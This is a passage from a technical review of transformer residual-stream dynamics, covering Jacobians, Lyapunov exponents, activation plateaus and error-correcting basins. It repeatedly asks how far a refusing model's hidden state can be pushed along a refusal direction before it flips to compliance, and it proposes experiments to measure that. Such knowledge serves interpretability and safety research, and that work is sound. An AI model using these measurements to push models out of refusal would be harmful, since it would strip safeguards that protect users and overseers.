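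Farid concludes that the whole forward pass stretches changes only moderately. Both final models multiply changes in their most sensitive direction by about a thousand, but much of that is growth of the stream itself. Farid's averages imply that the stream in the final Pythia-70M becomes very roughly 200 times longer, so changes in the most sensitive direction grow only three- to tenfold relative to the stream. Dividing by the stream's growth may overcorrect, because a few entries in trained models are far larger than the rest and can make up most of the stream's length.

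In trained GPT-2, tokens do not cluster with depth as the idealised attention model predicts. Farid also suggests a reason: the learned attention matrices and MLPs may pull tokens in different directions, much as metronomes with different natural speeds are hard to synchronise. Farid has not tested this explanation.

### Larger models concentrate their sensitivity

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, by Jesseba Fernando and Grigori Guitchounts, reports a similar mismatch between layers in models much larger than Pythia-160M. They computed exact layer Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text, then compared the 64 directions that each layer writes most strongly with the 64 that the next layer amplifies most. The overlap was at or near chance in all three models. In OLMo it was already that low with random weights, so training cannot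 have caused the mismatch there.

Fernando and Guitchounts measured how widely the stretching is spread by effective rank, which is high when many directions share the stretching and close to 1 when a single direction dominates. Llama's last layer alone had an effective rank of about 436, but the product of all 32 layers' Jacobians had an effective rank of 6.7. For OLMo, the effective rank of the product fell from about 326 to about 42 over training.

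The effective-rank result shows that Llama is far more sensitive to a few input directions than to the rest. A random push mostly misses those few, since typically only about 4% of its length lies inside any given set of seven directions out of 4,096. The result does not establish the paper's conclusion that only about seven directions "survive end-to-end". A matrix that stretches one direction a thousandfold and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged erases nothing, yet its effective rank is about 1.06.

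Fernando and Guitchounts also examined eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix scales the special directions that it does not turn. In Llama's layers 5 to 19, only 17 to 30% of the eigenvalues were larger than 1 in size. That may sound like stability, but consider the matrix

[ 0.5  10 ]
[ 0    0.5 ]

A matrix whose only eigenvalue is 0.5 can still enlarge a small change tenfold the first time it is applied. If every layer applied this same matrix, the change would eventually shrink towards zero. But a transformer has a limited number of layers and applies a different matrix at each one, so the singular values, which measure how much a single application can stretch a change, are a better guide than the eigenvalues.

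The researchers computed these Jacobians by passing each token through a layer on its own, so the figures leave out any effect that attention carries from one token to another. Farid's 16-token measurement includes these effects.

Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, seem to report the opposite. Across more than 30 language models, they found that the most stretched directions of different layers line up. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, this coupling grew during training and was strongest between neighbouring layers. However, they left out the identity term of the residual connection, and they compared one layer's inputs with another layer's inputs, and outputs with outputs. Suppose two identical layers each turn an eastward change into a northward one four times as long, and a northward change into an eastward one half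 as long. By their measure, the two layers match perfectly. Yet together the layers only double either change, because one quadruples it and the other halves it. Both findings can therefore be correct, though nobody appears to have measured both in one model.

### What happens to a displaced hidden state

Jacobians predict how a small change will grow or shrink, but a more direct test is to displace a hidden state and track it through later layers. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Transformer Dynamics*. They first looked at the undisturbed model and found that individual coordinates of the residual stream keep much of their value from layer to layer, with correlations above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and higher ones later. This continuity is not evidence that the layers correct errors, because the residual connection copies every coordinate forward by default,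 and layers that added nothing would give correlations of exactly 1. Fernando and Guitchounts nevertheless considered it unexpected, since nothing in the design gives a single coordinate a meaning of its own.

For the displacement test, the researchers reduced the hidden states of all layers to the two directions of greatest variation. They laid a grid of points over this plane, typically ten by ten, replaced the hidden state at a chosen layer with each point in turn, and followed its path through the next twelve half-layers (attention and the MLP count as half a layer each). The input was "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that.", a computer's refusal in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The model only read this sentence, and the researchers did not measure whether it would refuse anything.

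After displacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the paths tended to return toward the undisturbed one. Paths displaced at layer 0 often ended far from it, and those displaced at layer 31 recovered even less. Fernando and Guitchounts describe "attractor-like dynamics in the lower layers", although paths displaced at the middle layers recovered best. The failure at layer 31 fits the prediction that a path needs later layers in order to recover, but this doesn't explain the failure at layer 0, where every layer was still to come.

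The size of the jumps may explain this, because hidden states are much shorter in the early layers and a jump to the same grid point disturbs them far more. Each replacement also deleted everything in the hidden state outside the plane. The experiment therefore tested large jumps, and it tracked recovery in only two of 4,096 dimensions, so the states could have remained displaced in the others. The researchers suggest gentler tests, such as injecting noise or swapping in states from other inputs.

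Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, tested much smaller disturbances on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They slightly changed one token's starting vector in random directions. The resulting difference grew quickly over the first few layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and shrank again in the last layers. Phi-4-mini, which has a different design, behaved the same way. The researchers found that attention and the MLP can each stretch changes at every layer, while normalization counteracts this by dividing by the hidden state's length and removing any change along the hidden state's direction.

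The late shrinking is a mild sign of recovery and counts against the concern, based on the idealised model of Isobe and colleagues, that the last layers of a trained network might amplify a change. But in the middle layers the difference was nearly proportional to the size of the original change, with a fitted exponent of 0.993, as expected when changes are too small to reach a boundary. Near a boundary, doubling the change would much more than double the effect, so this experiment could not have found a threshold.

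### Ridges of high exponents between classes

If small changes shrink inside basins and grow between them, exponents should be high along the boundaries. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, found this pattern in small classifiers without attention. They trained networks to tell whether a point in the plane lies inside or outside a circle. In narrow, deep networks, high exponents formed a ridge along the circle, and small changes grew most in the direction across it.

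The researchers then trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units each to recognise handwritten digits. Exponents were small or negative in the middle of each digit's cluster and larger between clusters. When they altered an image of a 9 step by step until the network classified it as a 4, the exponent rose toward the boundary between the two digits and fell beyond it. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) reports that ridges of large exponents also match class boundaries in networks that replace layers with a differential equation.

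There are two reasons not to expect an equally clear ridge between refusal and compliance. Storm and colleagues found that the ridges faded as they widened the layers, and a language model's layers are thousands of units wide. The other reason comes from Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, who proved that a ridge in the hidden state need not mark a boundary at all. Their example turns an input x into two hidden coordinates:

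h = (tanh x, tanh 2(x − 1))

The classifier uses only the first coordinate, so its boundary is at x = 0. The largest stretch is 1.01 on the boundary and 2.04 at x = 1, where the decision does not change. The stretch at x = 1 is larger because the second coordinate stretches strongly, but the classifier does not use that coordinate. In the first coordinate alone, the stretch is 1 on the boundary and 0.42 at x = 1. Layers can therefore stretch small changes strongly while the output barely changes.

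The result also depends on whether sensitivity is measured in the classifier's raw score or in the probability computed from it. Panahi and colleagues analysed an idealised problem with two bell-shaped classes and the cross-entropy loss, which is also the usual loss for language models. The raw score was equally sensitive everywhere, and a ridge of higher sensitivity appeared only after the score was converted to a probability. With three classes, parts of the boundary could even be a local minimum of the exponent.

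### What an exponent for refusal would measure

An ordinary exponent describes the most stretched direction, which may have nothing to do with refusal. It also compares a state only with its closest neighbours. In the toy model, a state pushed to 0.1 is back at 0.92 after 32 layers, but two neighbouring states that start near 0.1 end up about 1.5 times as far apart, so the exponent is slightly positive (+0.014) even though the state recovers. A state pushed to −0.1 has the same exponent but ends in compliance.

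A measurement specific to refusal would need harmful requests that the model refuses, a score for refusal at the output (such as the log-odds of a refusing first word) and a small push along the refusal direction. Let g_l be the change in the score per unit of push at layer l, and g_L the same quantity at the last layer L. The exponent would then be

λ_refusal = (1/(L − l)) ln |g_l / g_L|

The formula gives ln 0.8 for the toy model at refusal, as expected, and zero for a network whose layers do nothing. A negative value would mean that the layers in between weaken the push. The formula drops the sign of the resulting change, so an experimenter would have to record separately whether a push toward compliance ended up strengthening refusal. Finding a threshold would still require larger pushes.

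No such measurement seems to exist as of December 2026, although several studies come close to parts of it. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measures the hidden state's component along a harm direction across the layers of a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on safety data. For harmful prompts, the component is near zero until about layer 8, then climbs steadily to about 0.4 or more in the late layers. For harmless prompts, it stays near zero on average. The two kinds of prompt therefore separate with depth, but this doesn't show what happens to one prompt's hidden state after a small change. The result also concerns the recognition of harm rather than refusal.

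*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* covers both Jacobians and refusal, but its figures are only for selected coordinates. It also notes that exact Jacobians change with the prompt, so exponents from Wikipedia text can't replace measurements on harmful requests.

Other work offers ways to track how a small change at one token affects other tokens. *Neural ODE Transformers* (2025) derives the sensitivity of one token to another in a continuous version of a transformer. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) treats token position as space and depth as time, so that an exponent can track a change as it moves along the text and through the layers. This could matter for refusal, because the signal for harm is clearest at the end of the user's instruction, while the signal for refusing is clearest a few tokens later.

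*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) is the only study here that records both contraction and refusal. The researchers injected noise of increasing strength into looped models. In one model, LoopUS, the loop kept contracting up to strength 4, even though 71 to 89% of the answers were broken at strengths 2 and 4, so a hidden state can evidently settle in the wrong place. One of the tested configurations refused at a rate of 0.65 to 0.67 up to strength 1, 0.57 at strength 2 and 0.01 at strength 4. The sudden drop resembles a threshold, but noise that strong may simply have made the replies incoherent.

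## Regions where the output barely changes, and the directions least protected

Lyapunov exponents describe changes too small to reach a boundary, so they don't measure how far a hidden state has to move before the output changes. A simple way to measure that distance is to make larger changes, moving in small steps from one prompt's hidden state to another's and letting the model finish its calculation from each point. In most of the language models researchers have tried, the output barely changes at first, then changes abruptly, then barely changes again. The two flat stretches are called plateaus. These experiments used ordinary text and measured the output as a whole, so applying their results to refusal is an inference.

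### The interpolation test

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, set out the test in its usual form. One of their pairs of prompts differs only in the last word:

- "The house at the end of the street was very"
- "The house at the end of the street was in"

The test has five steps.

1. Run both prompts and record the last token's hidden state after the first layer. Call the two states A and B.
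2. Pick a fraction α between 0 and 1 and compute the point A + α(B − A), which is A at α = 0 and B at α = 1.
3. Run the first prompt again, put this point in place of A, and let the remaining layers finish.
4. Measure how far the final hidden state lands from the one that the first prompt normally produces. With F for the remaining layers, this distance is d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖.
5. Repeat for 50 values of α and plot d(α)/d(1), which starts at 0 and ends at 1.

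Each point is a separate push, and a larger α means a longer push. If the remaining layers did nothing, d(α)/d(1) would equal α and the plot would be a straight diagonal line. The toy model, with refusal at +1 and compliance at −1, gives a different curve. The table shows how far the toy model's output has moved from refusal toward compliance for three starting points on the line between them.

| Starting point (share of the way to compliance) | After 3 layers | After 10 layers | After 32 layers |
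|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19% | 8% | 0% |
| 45% | 43% | 37% | 4% |
| 55% | 57% | 63% | 96% |

The curve is still close to the diagonal after three layers, but after 32 it is flat at both ends and very steep in the middle.

Real models produce curves of this kind when the two prompts call for different continuations. In Qwen2-0.5B, the first prompt above leads to "quiet" and the second to "a", and the curve between them had two plateaus and a sharp jump. The gap between the model's scores for the two continuations followed a similar curve, so the jump in the hidden state affects what the model predicts. A pair with nearly the same meaning, in which a dusty book gives off a cloud of "mist" or "dust", produced an almost straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that such pairs share one region and that dissimilar pairs lie in different ones. Each curve is divided by its own endpoint, which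 may be small, so an almost straight line can represent a small change in output. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because they distinguish more finely between similar prompts.

The researchers then ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books through OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median curve was steeper in the larger models and grew steeper during training. OLMo models with random initial weights gave nearly straight lines. The steepening levelled off sooner in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B.

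A steeper median could mean that more pairs of prompts have a boundary between them, or that the boundaries are sharper. To check the second possibility, the researchers mapped a flat slice through three hidden states of OLMo-7B and coloured each point by which of the three states' outputs its own output most resembled. Early in training the colours blended smoothly. Later the slice divided into solid patches, and the borders between them kept getting sharper.

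GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models gave similar results, but Janiak and colleagues name Gemma as an exception, without giving details. The exception may depend on the model version or the test, since *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B by rotating hidden states instead of moving between prompts.

### How flat the plateaus are

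Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel used rotation in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), a few months before Janiak's group published. They took short pieces of web text and, in an early layer of GPT-2 small, rotated the last token's hidden state toward a random direction while keeping its length fixed. The predicted probabilities barely changed until the state had turned by about 40 degrees. Hidden states drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution had no such plateau. The output is therefore protected around the states that real text produces, but not everywhere.

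The 40-degree figure depends on how one measures the output. Heimersheim and Mendel used KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that KL divergence gives a step-shaped curve even if the push comes just before the final matrix, where no layers remain to correct it. Distances between hidden states avoid this problem, and Heimersheim and Mendel saw plateaus in those as well. But by that measure, Giglemiani and colleagues describe the stretch before the jump as a sloped straight line rather than a flat one, with a slope that varies from case to case.

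When they replaced one real hidden state with another in 100 equal steps, the output changed fastest at step 52 on average, and usually between steps 30 and 70. So a state can usually take on nearly a third of another prompt's hidden state before the output changes abruptly. When the target was instead a random point with the same overall statistics as real states, the average was step 65.

The same group tried to build artificial hidden states with plateaus. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They chose dictionary entries that matched those in real states in how often they occur and in the angles between them, but the plateaus around the artificial states were still less pronounced than those around real ones.

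### Plateaus sharpen with every layer

In 2025, researchers studied how plateaus develop across the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. At one layer, they moved the last token's hidden state from its value for one prompt to its value for another, and they recorded the result at every later layer. Each additional layer flattened the plateaus and steepened the jump between them. Making the change earlier, while still reading the result at the last layer, had the same effect. The researchers also fixed the number of layers between the change and the reading, then moved both along the network. Larger gaps gave sharper plateaus, but a gap of the same size sharpened them less late in the network.

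These results fit stability theory's prediction that recovery grows with the number of layers left. They also rule out the possibility that the layers do nothing, because the curve would then be a diagonal regardless of the number of layers. The sharpening is weaker late in the network, which fits the slower correction that theory predicts for the late layers of Pre-LN models such as GPT-2, but the experiment did not test whether slower correction is the cause.

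To find the component responsible, the researchers then froze the attention outputs, replacing them with their average over all the steps from one prompt to the other so that attention could no longer respond to the change. The curves hardly moved, but when they froze the MLP outputs in the same way, the plateaus disappeared. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026), which mapped basins with circular probes, also attributes the correction mainly to MLPs. These findings fit poorly with the theory of token clusters, which explains long-lived states by attention alone.

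Attention could still matter more for refusal than it did in the GPT-2 test. The prompts in that test differed only in the last token, so the earlier text available to attention was always the same. Harmful and harmless requests differ in earlier tokens, and attention has to carry that difference to the position where the reply begins.

Layer normalization does not seem to be necessary. A version of GPT-2 Large without it gave almost the same curves. However, its makers started from the ordinary model, replaced the normalization with a simpler operation and trained it further, so the MLPs may now do some of what normalization does in the original.

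The researchers measured each MLP's sensitivity, as the overall size of its Jacobian, at every step along the line between the two prompts. The sensitivity spiked at the same place as the jump. The spike was broad in early layers and narrow in late ones, partly because the earlier layers had already moved most of the points toward one end or the other and left few near the boundary. The MLP neurons also switched on and off more often per unit of distance at the boundary than elsewhere.

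### How expansive layers can still produce plateaus

Training sharpens plateaus, but Farid found that it also makes single layers more expansive in the Pythia models. These results are compatible for two reasons, though they seem to conflict because a plateau is a region where changes have little effect.

One is that Farid's per-layer exponent describes the direction that a layer stretches most, while an interpolation follows a single line. Give the toy model a second coordinate, z. Odd layers multiply z by 9, even layers divide it by 9, and the refusal coordinate x follows its usual rule. In the refusal state, the largest stretch is 9 in odd layers and 0.8 in even ones, so the average per-layer exponent is

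(ln 9 + ln 0.8)/2 = 0.99

Despite this apparent strong expansion, z is back where it started after 32 layers, and the exponent of the whole stack is zero. Moving x from refusal to compliance gives exactly the curve in the table above. If training raised the factor from 9 to 90, the average per-layer exponent would rise to 2.14, but the plateaus would not change. Farid's result has the same form, because the directions that successive layers stretch become less aligned during training.

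The other reason is that the interpolation test divides by the distance between the two outputs. Suppose the remaining layers double every distance between A and B, except in the middle hundredth of the line, which they stretch 800-fold. The whole line becomes

0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 800 = 9.98

times as long. Just before the middle, the output has covered 0.99 of those 9.98 units, or 10%. Just after it, the output has covered 90%. The plot shows two plateaus and a cliff, although the layers have not shrunk anything. It also shows the gentle slope that Giglemiani and colleagues saw before the jump.

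*How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?* (2023) reports that training stretches the space along decision boundaries in small classifiers, and that deep image classifiers behave similarly. Storm and colleagues found the same pattern, which appeared as ridges of high exponents. But stretching at boundaries cannot by itself explain Farid's exponents, because Farid measured them at the hidden states of ordinary prompts, which should lie on plateaus. The stretching at those states must be mostly in directions that later layers do not amplify further.

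Plateaus are therefore good evidence for a threshold but weaker evidence for recovery. A hidden state pushed partway toward a boundary may move back to where it would have been, or it may stay displaced while the layers stretch the boundary region so much that the displacement looks small. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to plot d(α) without dividing by d(1) and compare it with the size of the original push and the growth of the residual stream.

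### Why some directions should have less protection

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than its hidden state has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in the hidden state that represents one concept, such as the past tense or the French language. The features cannot all be at right angles, so each active feature also has a small component along many others. This interference is harmless if the network only stores features, but if it also computes with them, the errors can build up from layer to layer unless something removes them.

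To remove interference, the layers must distinguish small amounts of many features from the large amount of one feature that represents a real concept. Suppose the layers erase any feature whose amount is below 1. A push of 1.2 along a single feature gets through. The same push split evenly between two features at right angles puts only 1.2/√2 ≈ 0.85 on each, so the layers erase both parts. A network that corrects errors this way is most sensitive along individual features and less sensitive along mixtures of them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction.

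In the first attempt to test it, Heimersheim and Mendel pushed a hidden state toward another real hidden state, which should change a few hundred features, and found that the output changed sooner than after a push toward a random point. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) then introduced a better baseline. Lee (2024) explains that the old one was flawed because the researchers had obtained the direction by subtracting the original state from another, so a push along it also removed part of the original state. Heimersheim later noted in the first report that this may largely account for the difference.

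### The shape of a plateau's edge

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim avoid this problem by comparing concept directions with mixtures of those same directions. They built 33 concept directions from matched prompts, for example by averaging the difference between the hidden states of sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home". Fourteen were for contrasts such as gender, wealth and tense, ten were for natural languages and nine were for programming languages.

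They then took 30 five-token pieces of web text, rotated the last token's hidden state at layer 2 toward a chosen direction, and recorded how far the hidden state at the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which the median movement over the 30 texts passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest movement that the less effective direction could cause, so both directions were sure to cross it.

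The researchers measured this angle for each direction alone and for mixtures of the two in different proportions. Write a and b for the amounts of push along the two directions when a mixture breaks the plateau, and a₁ and b₁ for the amounts that each direction needs alone. The results fitted the curve

(a/a₁)^p + (b/b₁)^p = 1

This is a superellipse whose shape depends on the exponent p. At p = 2 it is an ordinary ellipse, and a mixture of the two directions breaks the plateau as easily as either alone, after adjusting for their different sensitivities. At larger p, the curve bulges outward at the diagonal, so a mixture has to go further to break the plateau. As p grows without limit, the curve approaches a rectangle, where each direction has an independent threshold, as in the example with the push of 1.2.

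For wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, p was 2.40, and the measured points lay within about 1.2% of the fitted curve on average. The averages for each kind of direction were as follows.

| Kind of direction in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, from matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Most active SAE dictionary entries | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
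| Directions found by searching for large effects | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Differences between random pairs of texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Directions of greatest variation (PCA) | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The fourth row is the most useful control. The researchers built these directions like the concept directions, by averaging differences between real hidden states, but paired the texts at random. If this method caused the high exponents, the random pairs should have produced high exponents too. The evidence for the third row is weaker because its interval overlaps those of the controls.

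When the researchers gradually turned the concept directions toward random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. For concept directions, p stayed above 2 in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Aya Expanse and Yi families. It also stayed above 2 when they pushed at layers 5, 10 and 20, halved or doubled the threshold, or measured the output in other ways. Across all these variations, the mean p was between 2.24 and 2.63.

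The true features of a language model are unknown, so the researchers also tested a small two-layer network that removes noise from its input and whose features they knew. In that network, p was between 3 and 3.4. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they used directions that only roughly matched the true features, with a cosine of about 0.8. The value of 2.3 in language models could therefore come from imprecise concept directions, and p could be higher for the true features. But the small network uses an unusual activation function and features that are either on or off, and the researchers put little weight on its exact numbers.

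### From two directions to many

The superellipse extends to mixtures of more than two directions, if one assumes that the same rule holds. Take n directions at right angles, each of which alone breaks the plateau at a push of length 1. A push of length s, split equally among them, puts s/√n on each. The plateau breaks when

n (s/√n)^p = 1, which gives s = n^(1/2 − 1/p)

At p = 2 the exponent is zero, so an equal mix of directions tolerates no larger a push than a single direction does. At p = 2.3 the exponent is about 0.065, so a mix of two directions tolerates a push 2^0.065 ≈ 1.05 times as large as a single direction does. For 1,000 directions, the push can be 1,000^0.065 ≈ 1.6 times as large.

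The first number is close to what the researchers measured. The second is an extrapolation, since they mixed only two directions at a time, and results from their own small network are a reason to distrust it. In one version of that network, with 8,192 features, single features broke the plateau at pushes of about 4.1 to 4.3, and an even mix of two features broke it at 4.70. The measured ratio was about 1.12, close to the 1.11 that the formula predicts for the fitted exponent of 2.91. For an equal mix of all 8,192 features, the formula predicts about four times the push needed for a single feature. Random directions, which spread over all the features though not equally, broke the plateau at 5.93, only 1.4 times the push for a single feature. If language models behave similarly, 1.6 is probably too high.

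The exponent also doesn't reflect how sensitive each direction is by itself, because the researchers divided that out before fitting. By one measure of the output, the most sensitive direction they tested was about 70 times as sensitive as the least. The choice of direction can therefore matter far more than whether a push is pure or mixed.

### Would correct behaviour be enough?

A reader of Heimersheim and Mendel's report objected that plateaus can arise without error correction. Many slightly different texts have the same continuation, so a model that predicts well has to treat their slightly different hidden states alike. That alone would produce plateaus around real states, while training does not require any consistency for states that never occur in practice. The second finding can be explained by assuming only that the model reads concepts off along particular directions. In a space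 of many dimensions, a random push is nearly at right angles to all of these directions, so it has little effect compared with a push along one of them.

Heimersheim replied that this explains why to expect the model to be robust but not how its layers achieve it. When the pushes came at the 12th layer of GPT-2 small instead of the 2nd, the contrast between real and random disappeared, so it doesn't come merely from turning the final hidden state into probabilities. The layers in between must limit the effect of the push. The way they do this need not involve superposition, and Heimersheim accepted that the results do not show that superposition exists.

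Correct predictions also do not determine where a network stretches its hidden states. In the two-class problem of Panahi and colleagues, replacing cross-entropy with squared error makes the raw score most sensitive at the boundary instead of equally sensitive everywhere, yet both classifiers make the same decisions. In a small experiment, the same researchers fine-tuned a classifier to concentrate the stretching in its hidden layers around the boundary, and its accuracy hardly changed. A network can therefore predict just as well without such a sharp contrast, though the objection may still be right that good prediction favours plateaus.

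The superellipse measurements are harder to explain by directions alone. Suppose later layers read off the amounts a and b along two directions and change the output in proportion, in two directions at right angles. The output then moves by

√((w₁a)² + (w₂b)²)

where w₁ and w₂ are the strengths of the two effects. All the mixtures that reach a given threshold lie on an ellipse, so p is exactly 2. This account can explain why a concept direction has more effect than a random one, but not why it has more effect than a mixture of two concept directions. Exponents above 2 require a nonlinear response that treats the pure directions differently, such as a threshold for each feature.

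That does not prove error correction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that plateaus may instead reflect a general robustness learned in training. Real hidden states may also lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and the layers may return small departures to it. The researchers also tried to discover new features by searching for directions with high exponents, but in preliminary tests the search found directions that did not otherwise behave like features. A high exponent may therefore be necessary for a feature, but it is not sufficient to identify one.

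### Refusal among the tested concepts

The study's 14 contrasts included refusal, honesty and sentiment. The paper gives no separate exponent or plateau-breaking angle for refusal, so it is unclear whether the average of about 2.3 for concept directions applies to it.

Even a separate figure would need careful interpretation. The main experiment pushed hidden states at layer 2, but in the version of Llama-3.1-8B studied in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, the signal for harm stayed near zero until about layer 8, so a refusal direction from layer 2 may capture the wording of the example prompts more than any decision to refuse. The pushes also started from neutral web text, so the experiment measured how easily the model leaves an ordinary state along the refusal direction, not how easily it leaves a refusal. Finally, the output measure was how far the whole hidden state moved, and a model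 that has left its plateau might still refuse in different words.

If the refusal direction behaves like the other concepts, the plateau around a refusal would be slightly narrower along that direction than along its mixtures with other features. At p = 2.3, mixing it equally with one other feature of the same sensitivity would raise the push needed to break the plateau by about 5%. This agrees qualitatively with the toy model, where the layers correct pushes toward the boundary least. But the effect is small compared with the 70-fold range in sensitivity between directions, so it is more important to find out how far a refusing hidden state can move along the refusal direction alone. An experimenter could measure this by taking harmful requests that the model refuses, pushing along that direction at the layers where refusal has formed, and recording whether the model still refuses.

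## Separate refusal and compliance basins in Llama 3 8B Instruct

Finlayson and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire and five American universities, ran the most direct test so far of whether refusal has its own basin. In October 2026 they measured how strongly a stack of layers in Llama 3 8B Instruct stretches the space around the model's hidden states at points along the refusal direction. They found two regions of low stretching, one containing the hidden states of refusals and the other those of ordinary answers. Most of the paper's statistics come from general text and from switching between languages, so the case for the refusal basins depends partly on those experiments.

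### A circle through a hidden state

Take a hidden state x and a direction u of length 1 at right angles to it. The probe is the circle

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

where x̂ is x scaled to length 1. The circle passes through x at 0°, points entirely along u at 90° and reaches −x at 180°. Every point on it has the same length as x. The researchers send the points through a block f of one or more layers, which turns the circle into another closed curve, η(θ) = f(γ(θ)). The speed of this curve, ‖η̇(θ)‖, is the distance the output moves per unit of angle.

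By the chain rule, η̇(θ) is the block's Jacobian applied to γ̇(θ), and γ̇(θ) always has length ‖x‖. Speed divided by ‖x‖ is therefore the factor by which the block stretches a small change along the circle. The experimenter chooses which direction to probe, such as refusal, whereas a Lyapunov exponent describes whichever direction stretches most. In the paper, a basin is a range of angles with low speed, and a barrier is a peak in speed between two basins. To draw maps, the researchers add a second direction and measure how much the block enlarges each small patch of the resulting sphere.

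They chose circles because straight lines caused two problems. Layers normalize their input vector, so they respond mainly to its direction. Far out along a straight line, the direction hardly changes, so the block adds nearly the same vector to every point. Also, a straight push at right angles to a state can never turn it by a full 90°, and a push as long as the state itself turns it by 45°.

Keeping the hidden state's length constant is a reasonable simplification for most concepts. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained simple classifiers to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Classifiers given only the hidden state's direction did almost as well as those given the whole state, while those given only its length did little better than chance. Length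 still affected fluency. When the researchers turned states strongly toward a concept, the models predicted ordinary text best if the states were also made 20% longer, among the lengths tested. A circle can therefore locate the point where a concept changes, but it misses disturbances of length. The researchers did not test refusal.

Evidence from the layers themselves supports the same conclusion. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) splits each MLP update into a part that turns the hidden state and a part that changes its length. Keeping only the turning part raised the tested models' prediction error by 0.07 to 1.72, while keeping only the length-changing part raised it by 7.19 to 12.96, almost as much as removing the MLPs.

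### Barriers between natural states

Before studying refusal, Finlayson's group examined the hidden states that Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B produce on random web documents. They compared these natural states with synthetic ones that share some of their statistics. "Shuffled" states take each coordinate from a different natural state. "Gaussian" states are drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariances as the natural states. A third kind points in random directions and matches only the lengths of the natural states.

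On a circle through one natural state, the speed was low around the state and peaked near 90° on either side. This is weak evidence of error correction, because a linear block can produce the same profile without any boundaries. For example, if a block quadruples everything along x and leaves everything along u unchanged, the speed in units of ‖x‖ is 1 at 0° and 4 at 90°. In a single layer, synthetic states also had much the same speed profiles as natural ones.

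A circle through two natural states is a better test. For any linear block, the squared speed has the form

‖η̇(θ)‖² = A + B cos(2θ + φ)

with constants A, B and φ, so its low points are exactly 180° apart. Two basins that lie closer together than that require a nonlinear block. Finlayson and colleagues found such pairs of basins when they sent the circles through several layers, for example layers 16 to 19 of Llama. A barrier stood between the two natural states, while two synthetic states usually shared one wide basin.

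To measure the difference, they took 128 new pairs of states and tried to tell natural from synthetic pairs by barrier height alone, counting the height as zero if both states were in the same basin. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a random natural pair has a higher barrier than a random synthetic one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Natural pairs compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
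|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian pairs | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| Shuffled pairs | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

The Gaussian states have the same averages and covariances as the natural ones, so the barriers must depend on some other property of real hidden states. This fits the earlier finding that plateaus in GPT-2 are less pronounced for artificial states. It also fits Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's evidence that layers respond differently to concept directions than to mixtures, since a Gaussian sample combines features in ways that text may never produce.

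### How synthetic states drift toward natural ones

Barriers show that the layers push different states apart. The researchers separately used the length of the hidden state to study whether the layers also pull an abnormal state back.

An update δ in a random direction is almost at right angles to x and makes the state slightly longer. It makes the state shorter only if

⟨x, δ⟩ < −‖δ‖²/2

An update one third as long as the state shortens it only if the cosine between the two is below −1/6. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost never that far from a right angle, so shortening rarely happens by chance. Natural states grew moderately in most layers, while shuffled and Gaussian states shrank in many, which means the layers were cancelling part of the synthetic states.

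This growth rate alone separated natural from Gaussian states with an AUROC of 0.983 at layer 18 of Llama, 0.997 at layer 21 of OLMo and 0.965 at layer 26 of Qwen. It separated them poorly near the end of the network, with an AUROC of 0.555 at layer 31 of Llama and 0.478 at layer 36 of Qwen.

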